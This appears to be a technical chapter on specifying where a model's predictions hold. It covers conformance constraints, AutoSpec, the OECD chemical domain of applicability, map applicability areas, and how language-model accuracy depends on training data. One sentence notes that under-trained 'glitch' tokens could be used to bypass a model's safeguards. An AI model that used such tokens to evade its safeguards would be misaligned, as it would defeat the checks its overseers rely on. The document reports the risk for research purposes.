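A schema that checks each column separately is a box, so it accepts familiar values in unfamiliar combinations. Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, show how to learn rules that cover several columns at once. These are some of the flights in their example:

| Departure | Arrival | Duration (minutes) | Arrival − departure − duration |
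|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

The last flight lands the next morning, but the table has no arrival date. A large collection of daytime flights will include some that leave at 22:30, some that land at 06:10 and some that last 458 minutes, so the ranges of the individual columns include the overnight flight. The overnight flight can be detected from the difference in the last column, which is close to 0 for every daytime flight but 24 hours off for this one.

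Fariha and colleagues call such a rule a conformance constraint. It bounds a weighted sum of columns, here with weights 1, −1 and −1. The bounds are the sum's average over the training data plus or minus four standard deviations. A single odd row shifts these bounds less than it shifts the minimum and maximum. For the four daytime flights, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the sum must lie between about −15 and 14. A flight outside the bounds gets a violation score of 1 − e^(−z), where z is the distance beyond the bound in standard deviations. A flight with a sum of 20 minutes scores 0.80, and the overnight flight scores almost exactly 1.

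Fariha and colleagues find the weights with principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which data vary. They give the most weight to the directions with the least variation, which analysts usually discard, because a weighted sum that hardly varies gives a tight rule. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rows and with the cube of the number of columns, and their program took a few seconds on datasets of up to 6 million rows.

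A row can satisfy these constraints even if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data. If the training rows are (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30), the convex hull is a line segment that excludes (5, 50), but (5, 50) satisfies the constraints because it follows the same trend. The constraints also limit how far a row can lie along the trend. Here, the upper limit for the first value is four standard deviations above the average of 2, or about 5.3, so (6, 60) violates them.

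Errors can be expected outside the constraints for the same reason as with the toy networks f1 and f2. Suppose a linear model predicts a flight's delay. Adding 0.05 × (arrival − departure − duration) to its formula changes its prediction by at most a quarter of a minute for the four daytime flights, so the two models fit the training data almost equally well. On the overnight flight, their predictions differ by 72 minutes. Fariha and colleagues call an input unsafe if two models from the class under consideration agree with all the training data but disagree on that input. For linear models and data without noise, the unsafe inputs are exactly those that break some linear equation that every training row satisfies. This is a rare case where one can write down the whole region in which the data determine the answer, and that region extends far beyond the hull.

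They tested the idea on real flight records from 2008, training a linear model on daytime flights only.

| Flights | Average violation | Average error in predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training (daytime) | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| New, daytime | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| New, overnight | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| New, mixed | 8.87% | 38.60 |

In a sample of 1,000 mixed flights, every flight with a high violation also had a high error, but a few had a high error without much violation. The test was favourable because the researchers chose overnight flights knowing that they break the relation, and because the model was linear, like the constraints.

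In their second, less tailored experiment, a classifier learned to identify 15 people from 36 body-sensor readings taken while they lay, sat or stood. It then received data from people walking and running. As the share of moving people grew, the drop in accuracy closely tracked the average violation (a correlation of 0.99).

Linear constraints miss curved relations, although Fariha and colleagues note that kernel methods could extend them to some. The constraints can also flag inputs that the model handles well, if the model ignores the columns involved. They can also be hard to read. For the flight records, the program returned 0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0. This combines the simple rule about arrival times with a second one, that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile, and somebody who knew about aircraft had to separate them.

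### Boxes generated for network verification

Engineers usually write the input range for neural network verification by hand, as they did for ACAS Xu. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates it by training a decision tree on labelled data. The tests along each path from root to leaf, such as "is x₁ at most 0.5?", define a box of inputs. For classification, the output condition for each box is the most common label among the training examples in it. For numerical answers, the condition is the average answer in the box plus or minus one standard deviation.

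The table shows how the boxes did on data the program had not used to build them. An example agrees with its box if its true label meets the box's output condition.

| Task | Inputs | Examples outside every box | Examples that agree with their box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a spiral | 2 | 0 of 540 | 99.3% |
| Network throughput | 4 | 183 of 791,904 | 71.9% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | 0 of 798,114 | 99.96% |
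| Choice of radio beam | 4,096 | 0 of 45,000 | 43.2% |

Jin and colleagues also wrote throughput rules by hand. These covered only about 41% of the examples but were right for 89.6% of those. AutoSpec scores better on their combined measure of coverage and accuracy, but a caller who wants a precondition might prefer the handwritten rules because they are more often right where they apply.

AutoSpec's near-perfect coverage is also less useful than it looks, because its boxes divide up the whole input space and do not mark where the data end. In the published algorithm, a box starts with no limits and gains one from each test on its path through the decision tree, so the outermost boxes extend to infinity. For example, a tree trained on examples between 0 and 1 might have a last box that covers every x above 0.9, including x = 3.

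Each box comes with a guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, its true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. But the calculation divides the number of errors by all N examples, not just those inside the box. If a box contains 50 of the 50,000 examples and its condition is wrong for all 50, its accuracy by this definition is still 99.9%. A guarantee based on those 50 examples alone would need a margin of about 17 percentage points. The formula also requires a box chosen in advance, but the tree uses the same examples to choose its boxes.

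On the radio-beam task, every box passed the check on its guarantee, although 57% of the examples contradicted the box they fell into. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the number of inputs, and note that people could not write rules by hand for either of the two larger tasks. The kind of input probably matters too. The 78 intrusion-detection inputs describe a network connection, whereas the 4,096 beam inputs are raw samples of a radio signal, none of which is informative on its own.

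Generated boxes can still help find faults. Jin and colleagues ran a verifier on a small throughput model with AutoSpec's boxes and found a case in which the model predicted a sharp fall after past throughput had risen steadily.

### The chemical domain of applicability

Chemists have required a written range for about two decades. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Companies and regulators use QSARs in place of some laboratory tests. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging such models. The third requires "a defined domain of applicability", which is the range of chemical structures and responses within which the model predicts with a given reliability.

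The current rules for applying the principles appear in the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). An assessor first checks that the model's documentation defines the domain clearly enough to decide whether a given substance belongs to it. For each prediction, the assessor then checks whether the input is correct, whether the substance lies within the domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether it suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as when nobody can carry out the experiment but the regulator still needs a number. Substances near the boundary, or whose position is unclear, need a closer look at reliability. The second edition (2024) adds a form for reporting results that combine several predictions. The UK's advisory committee on mutagenicity,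 COM, sets the same condition on the domain in its *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*.

The domain can combine numerical ranges with chemical knowledge. The OECD describes a model whose domain is a range of physical properties but whose documentation restricts it to certain classes of organic chemical. A substance from another class falls outside the domain, even if all its values are in range. Assessors also check whether the training data include every structural fragment of the substance. Some QSARs look for fragments that cause harm, and such a model may predict no effect only because a fragment was missing from its training data.

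The OECD does not prescribe a method for drawing the boundary. A common choice for linear models is leverage, which measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data. Let X be a table with one row per training compound, containing a 1 followed by the compound's k descriptors (numbers that describe the molecule, such as its weight). For a new compound with the row x, written as a column, the leverage is

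h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The leverages of the n training compounds add up to k + 1, so their average is (k + 1)/n. The usual warning level is three times the average, or 3(k + 1)/n. With k = 5 descriptors and n = 100 compounds, it is 3 × 6/100 = 0.18.

The formula is equivalent to h = (1 + D²)/n, where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training compound. A compound at the average has a leverage of 0.01, and the warning level corresponds to D² = 17. If the descriptors are uncorrelated, this is a distance of about 4.1 standard deviations. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, the rule flags roughly 1% of new compounds from the same source. The domain is thus an ellipsoid, and describing it takes only 20 numbers, which are the 5 averages and 15 variances and covariances of descriptors that a chemist can measure or calculate.

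Leverage also has a known link to prediction error, but the link is weaker than its use as a warning suggests. If the linear formula is correct and the measurements have noise with standard deviation σ, the typical error of a prediction is σ√(1 + h). This is 1.005σ for an average compound and 1.086σ at the warning level, a difference of 8%. The main danger outside the domain is that the true relation may depart from the linear formula beyond the training data, which leverage does not measure.

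Different methods can disagree about the same compound. Suppose a model has one descriptor and 100 training compounds, with 50 spread evenly between 0 and 1, 49 spread evenly between 5 and 6, and one at 12. The table compares three rules for three new compounds.

| New compound | Between the minimum and maximum? | Leverage below 0.06? | Within 0.5 of a training compound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Yes | Yes (0.010) | No |
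| 11.9 | Yes | No (0.120) | Yes |
| −0.2 | No | Yes (0.025) | Yes |

Each rule rejects a different compound, so the rules disagree about all three. The compound at 3.0 is almost exactly at the average, where leverage is lowest, but no training compound is near it. A document that describes a compound as "inside the domain" is therefore incomplete unless it names the method.

A developer needs measured compounds on both sides of the boundary to judge which rule is right. The OECD asks for performance measured inside the domain, and notes that a narrower domain generally brings better performance. A developer can therefore improve the reported accuracy by shrinking the domain, and an assessor who sees only results from inside it cannot tell whether the excluded compounds were harder to predict. The OECD's experts also found no scientific consensus on how to measure predictive performance on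 new chemicals, and left the question out of the framework.

### The area of applicability of a map

Map-makers train models on samples from a limited number of places and then predict values for a whole continent or the whole world. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma give the example of a global map of soil worms that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although neither region supplied any training data. They propose marking the area of applicability, the part of the map where the error measured in cross-validation holds on average. In cross-validation, a developer predicts each part of the training data with a model trained on the other parts.

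Their method uses the same predictors as the model, such as temperature and rainfall:

1. Subtract each predictor's training average and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when somebody shuffles that predictor's values at random.
3. For each place on the map, find the distance to the nearest training point in these weighted units.
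4. Divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Compute the same index for each training point, ignoring the other points in its own fold. The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold.
6. Exclude every place whose index is above the threshold.

Weighting each predictor by its importance addresses a weakness of boxes and hulls, which exclude inputs because of features that don't affect the answer. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's cases, the predictors' importance ranged from 1.5 to 12. A difference of two standard deviations from the training data then adds 24 units of distance in the most important predictor but only 3 in the least important.

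They tested the method on simulated data so that they knew the correct value everywhere. Using real maps of 19 climate variables for Europe, they invented 81 quantities that depend on climate, drew samples of 25 to 100 places, and repeated each combination three times, which gave 972 prediction tasks. They compared several thresholds and found that, with the 95th percentile, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. The error outside the area was considerably larger.

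In one task, the invented quantity ranged from 0 to 1 and the model learned from 50 places. Its root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area the method accepted and 0.38 outside it. The method excluded parts of the Alps and the west coast of Norway, whose climates the sample did not cover. Across the map, the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the trees, the usual measure of uncertainty for a random forest, did not match the pattern of the errors.

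A second version of this task shows how the range depends on the error the developer claims. Meyer and Pebesma sampled 10 places around each of the 50 locations and ran cross-validation first with random folds and then with whole clusters held back.

| Folds | Error in cross-validation | Area of applicability | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | Smaller | 0.024 |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | Considerably larger | 0.043 |

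Both pairs of area and error are roughly correct. With random folds, each point has a nearly identical one in another fold, so the error is low but applies only very close to the sampled places. Combining the larger area with the lower error would have been wrong. Like a stated envelope, a range of this kind is meaningful only together with its error.

Meyer and Pebesma list several weaknesses in their own work. All 972 tasks had a similar design, and the invented quantity was a clear function of the predictors, so most errors came from gaps in the data. In tasks where the predictors explain less, the link between distance and error will be weaker. They used only random forests. They also exclude places far from the training data even though some predictions there may be accurate, because nobody can know in advance which ones are.

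A random forest gives the same predictions whether rainfall is in millimetres or on a logarithmic scale, but the distances to the training data change. If the training places have 10, 100 and 1,000 mm of rain and a new place has 400 mm, the nearest training value is 100 mm on the ordinary scale and 1,000 mm on the logarithmic one. As with probability densities, the developer has to choose a scale, because the data do not determine which is right.

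Later versions address some of these points. The 2021 journal version of *Predicting into unknown space?* replaces the 95th percentile with the largest dissimilarity among the cross-validated training points, after removing outliers. It also uses the relation between dissimilarity and cross-validated performance to estimate the error at each place, instead of only marking the place as inside or outside the threshold. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold, because the dissimilarity measure treats one isolated training point the same as a dense group at the same distance. Both versions still need a sensible scale and a sensible choice of folds.

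### What learned features take away

These methods work best when the inputs are few and meaningful, and when there is some reason to expect error to grow with distance. Raw pixels meet neither condition. An engineer could instead apply the methods to the features inside the sign reader's network, since a few hundred features are manageable. The Mahalanobis score from the detectors is essentially the leverage calculation applied to such features, with one centre for each class. Meyer and Pebesma mention earlier work that measured distances inside a neural network, but they did not adopt it because it would not carry over to random forests.

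The engineer would no longer be able to act on the result. An ecologist who finds that the Alps are outside the area can take samples there, and Meyer and Pebesma recommend using the index to plan such sampling. A chemist can check a compound's weight before choosing a model. But if the sign reader's check shows that feature 317 is too high, the driver can't avoid the situation and the manufacturer doesn't know what to photograph.

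Engineers would also have to rederive a range over learned features, along with its evidence, each time they retrained the model, whereas the relation between arrival, departure and duration holds for daytime flights regardless of the model.

Distance also becomes a less reliable sign of error, because learned features can omit what distinguishes two inputs, as they did for the dogs and cats. The photograph of the motorway roadworks may lie close to photographs of ordinary 120 signs in feature space, so its distance would be small even though the answer is wrong.

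Engineers can instead apply the methods to facts recorded with each image, such as the hour, the sun's height, the temperature, the type of road and the distance to the sign. A conformance constraint could relate the sun's height to the image's brightness, and so reject an image taken at ten in the evening that is as bright as one taken at noon. Engineers could also compute an area of applicability over these quantities, holding back one region or one drive at a time because photographs from the same drive resemble each other, as Meyer and Pebesma's clustered samples do. The results would be readable and would remain usable after retraining, although engineers would have to measure the new model's error again.

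A range of this kind covers only the variables that somebody recorded. It would exclude a snowstorm if the records include the weather, but it would not exclude a sticker on the sign. It would also need a check on combinations of factors, because the models in the block-pushing experiments failed even though each factor was familiar on its own.

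## Language models, whose training data are vast and mostly undisclosed

Chemists and map-makers can describe a range because they have a short list of named quantities and a copy of the training data, but callers of a language model usually have neither. The input is any string of text up to a length limit. The training text, or corpus, often runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers seldom publish it. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that the corpus is often unpublished even when anyone can download the model.

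Developers also train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The later stages add little human writing, but they change what the model does with a prompt, so two models with the same corpus can have different competence regions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture, but do not test, that pretraining still shapes a model more than the later stages do, because it is much longer.

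### What "inside the training data" could mean

Most prompts longer than a few words do not occur in the corpus. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most 8% of them. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but even a sensible question of 20 tokens is usually new. Exact comparison therefore fails for the same reason it failed for photographs in the Good-Turing example.

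A looser comparison must use features that can recur, such as tokens, names and numbers, the kind of task, or the text of the right answer. A prompt can be familiar in one of these ways and unfamiliar in another. "What is 23 times 18?" consists of common tokens and is a common kind of question, but the equation 23 × 18 = 414 may be rare in the training data.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

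The clearest mismatch between accepted inputs and training data is that a model's vocabulary can include tokens it was almost never trained on. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. That sample is often smaller than the model's training corpus and comes from elsewhere. A string that is frequent in the sample gets its own token, even if it almost never appears in the corpus.

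*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find such under-trained tokens from a model's parameters. Each token has an input embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In most models, training adjusts an embedding only when its token appears, while weight decay pulls it towards 0 at every step. If weight decay removes one part in 100,000 each time, less than 1% of an unused embedding remains after 500,000 steps. A very small embedding therefore suggests that its token was under-trained.

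Some models use the same embedding to represent a token as input and to score it as a possible next token. Training lowers the scores of tokens that are never the correct next token, so their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions. For these models, Land and Bartolo measure the angle between each embedding and the average embedding of tokens known to be unused.

The next step is to prompt the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. A token is confirmed as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. The method was checked on OLMo, a model with public training data. The suspicion scores tracked how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest to the most common. Testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the top 2% confirmed 175.

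| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Trained on the model's own corpus | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer | 151,646 | 2,450 |

Reusing a tokenizer seems to be a major cause of under-trained tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two share a tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has tokens for both the username "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", which hardly ever appears without "Fan". A single file can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, whose tokenizer data are public, to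 one list of solutions to a word game.

OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. They invented text and then could not distinguish it from the input, or they repeated themselves. Land and Bartolo also warn that attackers could use such tokens to bypass a model's safeguards, and that programs that pass web pages to a model may include them by accident. Work on repairs continues with methods such as *GlitchPatch* (2026), which splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model unchanged.

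"The text contains none of these tokens" is a usable precondition because a developer can derive it without the corpus, a program can check it against a list, and a caller can read it. But under-trained tokens typically make up only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, and nearly all unfamiliar prompts contain none of them, so they pass the check. Outsiders also cannot run the method on a closed model, because it needs the parameters. They can only try candidates from similar tokenizers and see whether the model can repeat them.

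### Frequent and rare terms

Even among terms common enough to be well trained, a model can handle some much better than others. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied models trained on the Pile, a public 800 GB corpus, and counted how often each number occurs in it. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few solved examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

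With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the products right. But its accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers was 77.6 percentage points higher than on the least frequent tenth. It must therefore have been right at least 77.6% of the time on the most frequent tenth and at most 22.4% on the least frequent. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occur on the order of millions of times in the Pile, so none of these questions contains an unfamiliar term.

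The gap does not prove that frequency causes accuracy. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and 20 × 18 is easier than 23 × 18 regardless of the corpus. When converting decades to years, GPT-J was almost perfect with eight examples and the gap was very small. The model seems to have learned to add a zero for rare and frequent numbers alike.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports a similar pattern in image-text models, which match pictures with written descriptions. Their accuracy on a concept rises in proportion to the logarithm of its count in the training data. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds five points, the next five points take another 90,000 examples. Accuracy was lowest on concepts that never occurred. For language models, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that how often a fact occurs strongly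 predicts whether a model can recall it, in every language examined, and that this relation appears early in training.

These studies compare questions within finished models, so they cannot separate the corpus from everything else that makes a question hard. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, instead trained models from scratch on different data. They measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark by the unigram cross-entropy

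UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. A corpus scores one bit lower if the benchmark's words are, on a geometric average, twice as frequent in it.

Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in each of two large corpora by how much they improved the corpus's match with seven benchmarks. They selected the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each corpus, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. For one corpus, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost exactly linearly, by about 14 points for each additional bit of match. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

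Each corpus they compared contained nearly all the benchmark words, but the words occurred at different frequencies, so a check for missing words would have found no difference. The result is stronger evidence of cause than the earlier correlations, although selecting documents by their words also selects for subject and style. It applies to small models without instruction tuning, which choose the most probable of the given answers.

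### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where how often a task appears in text should not matter, because each has a fixed rule and one right answer. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it returned a fluent, unrelated sentence about an apocalypse.

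The probability of the right answer also affected GPT-4's accuracy. The table shows its accuracy when the right answer was ordinary English and when it was an improbable string of words.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |

McCoy and colleagues trace these effects to pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing text in probable ways. They found that the probability of the answer mattered more than the probability of the prompt. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) reports a similar result for models that researchers had damaged, for instance by compressing them. In questions about capital cities, the popularity of the place in the question made no difference after controlling for the frequency of the answer.

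Preconditions are hard to write for language models because a precondition describes the input, while a model's errors depend partly on the answer, which the caller does not have yet. For example, someone who asks a model to decode a message cannot first check that the decoded message is ordinary English.

Training for reasoning reduces the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. For instance, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for the first letter. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with the letter i into reverse alphabetical order. The model also used far more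 steps on some rare versions, even when its accuracy was the same. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

Later work has found signs of the same problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, both trained by reinforcement learning, on arithmetic with altered rules, such as a different order of operations. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Both tended to apply the usual rules instead of the new ones.

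*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested several large models, including reasoning models, on shift ciphers again. It generated prompts that explain how to handle letters near the end of the alphabet, and these helped most with the rare shifts. Better instructions can therefore fix part of the weakness on rare tasks. GPT-J and GPT-4 are old, and their results should not be taken to represent current models. A model's accuracy on common tasks still seems a poor guide to its accuracy on rare ones.

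### An experiment with a known training distribution

Nobody outside the company can tell how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data. Voigt and colleagues built a small setting in which they could measure this distance. They listed about 7 million formulas that combine one variable x with up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and logarithm. A model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden formula and has to write a formula that reproduces them all.

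They placed every formula in two 32-dimensional spaces, one where formulas with similarly shaped graphs are close together and one where formulas with similar structures are. For example, x and x + x − x have the same graph but different structures.

The first experiment changed only how common each kind of formula was. Voigt and colleagues drew a million training formulas in three ways, either spread evenly over the possible graphs, spread evenly over the possible structures, or chosen for variety in both. The test formulas were new but came from the same overall set. The table gives the share of test formulas that each model solved on its first attempt.

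| Training formulas chosen for variety in | Tested on variety in both | Tested on variety in graphs | Tested on variety in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Graphs | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The second experiment tested a model on formulas from outside the support. The researchers drew a boundary around the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of a space, trained the model only on formulas inside it, and tested it on new formulas from both sides. In the space of graphs, the model solved 13.1% on either side. In the space of structures, it solved 18.8% inside the boundary and 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%.

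Voigt and colleagues emphasise the second result and conclude that these models struggle to write formulas with a new structure, but the first experiment shows the larger loss. The model trained for variety in graphs solved 30.5% of its own kind of test and 9.9% of the mixed test, a drop of two thirds, even though the mixed test stayed within the support. An easier test doesn't explain the difference, since the model trained for variety in both did no better on that test than on the others. Knowing that an input lies within the support may therefore be less useful to a caller than knowing how common that kind of input was in the training data.

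The second experiment also shows that whether an input is "outside the support" depends on how the inputs are described. Accuracy fell on formulas with unfamiliar structures but not on those with unfamiliar graphs, so an engineer who described the range by graphs would have drawn a boundary that made no difference to accuracy.

When the test formulas came from a different distribution than the training formulas, those a model solved were on average closer to their nearest training formula than those it failed. Voigt and colleagues suggest that large commercial models may do well on benchmarks because their training corpus is so vast that few questions are far from every training example. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show it, because the models tested had at most eight layers, wrote their answers without intermediate steps, and solved less than a third of the formulas at best.

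### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Another test gives large models tasks that their training data can hardly contain. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models, including reasoning models, to solve them in languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unusual languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt, and adding solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

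Sharma and Chopra could not see the corpora, so they estimated each language's rarity from the number of public GitHub projects labeled with it. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave some of the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs over many steps. The agents could test their code locally without limit and submit up to three answers to each problem. The table compares GPT-5.4, in its highest reasoning setting, with and without these tools, and also includes the weakest agent.

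| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, prompt only | GPT-5.4 as agent | Kimi K2.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

Python has 684,596 such projects. Among the unusual languages, though, rarity does not predict the results. GPT-5.4 did as well on Shakespeare as on Brainfuck, which is almost 200 times as common. The languages are also difficult by design, so scarce data are probably not the only reason for the low scores.

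The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck directly and instead wrote programs in Python, a familiar language, to generate the Brainfuck code. This let them name memory cells and reuse working parts. When the researchers forbade this strategy, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without a written description of the strategy, but 64 with a library of Python helper code. The competence region thus depends on both the model and its tools, so a caller who changes the tools can no longer rely on the old tests.

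The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, went further in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by designing tasks to be new. Each is a small game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols and avoided making the games resemble existing video games. They also compared the games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. Scores depend on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean it solved 60% of the games.

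People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported 30.16% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text.

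OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated, while the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The same model produced both scores, so training cannot explain the 37-point difference between them. As with the coding agents, much of the result depends on the software around the model.

It is less clear whether the rise from below 1% means that models now cope with tasks outside their training data. The foundation's own paper describes another possible explanation, in which a developer has a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The benchmark's own tasks would then be close to training examples that no person wrote. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that a Gemini 3 model used the colours that those benchmarks assign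 to numbers, although its prompt mentioned neither the benchmarks nor the colours.

Nobody has shown that the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, and the official games are private and meant to differ from the public ones. The paper's claim that reasoning models remain tied to domains covered by their knowledge was made when scores were near zero. Either the September scores count against that claim, or training had covered this kind of game by then. An outsider would need the training data, including the tasks that models generated, to tell which is true.

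### Searching an open corpus

Anyone can search the training data of the few models whose corpora are public. Infini-gram, a tool released in 2024, counts how often any string occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a string are adjacent in this list, so a program can find the first and the last by repeatedly halving the search range. For a trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps.

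OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. It favours stretches made of rarer tokens and shows the user the documents that contain them.

If a long passage in a model's output also appears in its training data, the model could have memorised it, and a user can read the original there. The match does not show that the document caused the answer or that it is right. A match between a test question and the training data is a warning, because a model that has seen the question may recall the answer. Kim and colleagues, for example, searched their four corpora for runs of 13 words that also occur in their benchmarks.

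The absence of a long string from the training corpus is almost uninformative, because most sensible sentences are absent. The absence of a short string, such as the name of a person or drug, is more informative, because models do worst on what they have rarely or never seen. Even then, the corpus may contain the name in another spelling or language. For this reason, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds up variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." when it counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in an OLMo corpus.

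Counts also depend on the search settings. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* took its counts from a public infini-gram index and later repeated the searches with a different setting. The two rankings of word pairs had a correlation of 0.88.

Callers of closed models have to use substitutes for the training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, and found that the number of times each is mentioned in an open corpus correlates strongly with views of its Wikipedia page. A rarely read page is therefore a reasonable sign that a model has learned little about its subject. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) took word frequencies from a public resource rather than from any model's corpus, and every model it tested still gave steadily lower probabilities to sentences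 with rarer words.

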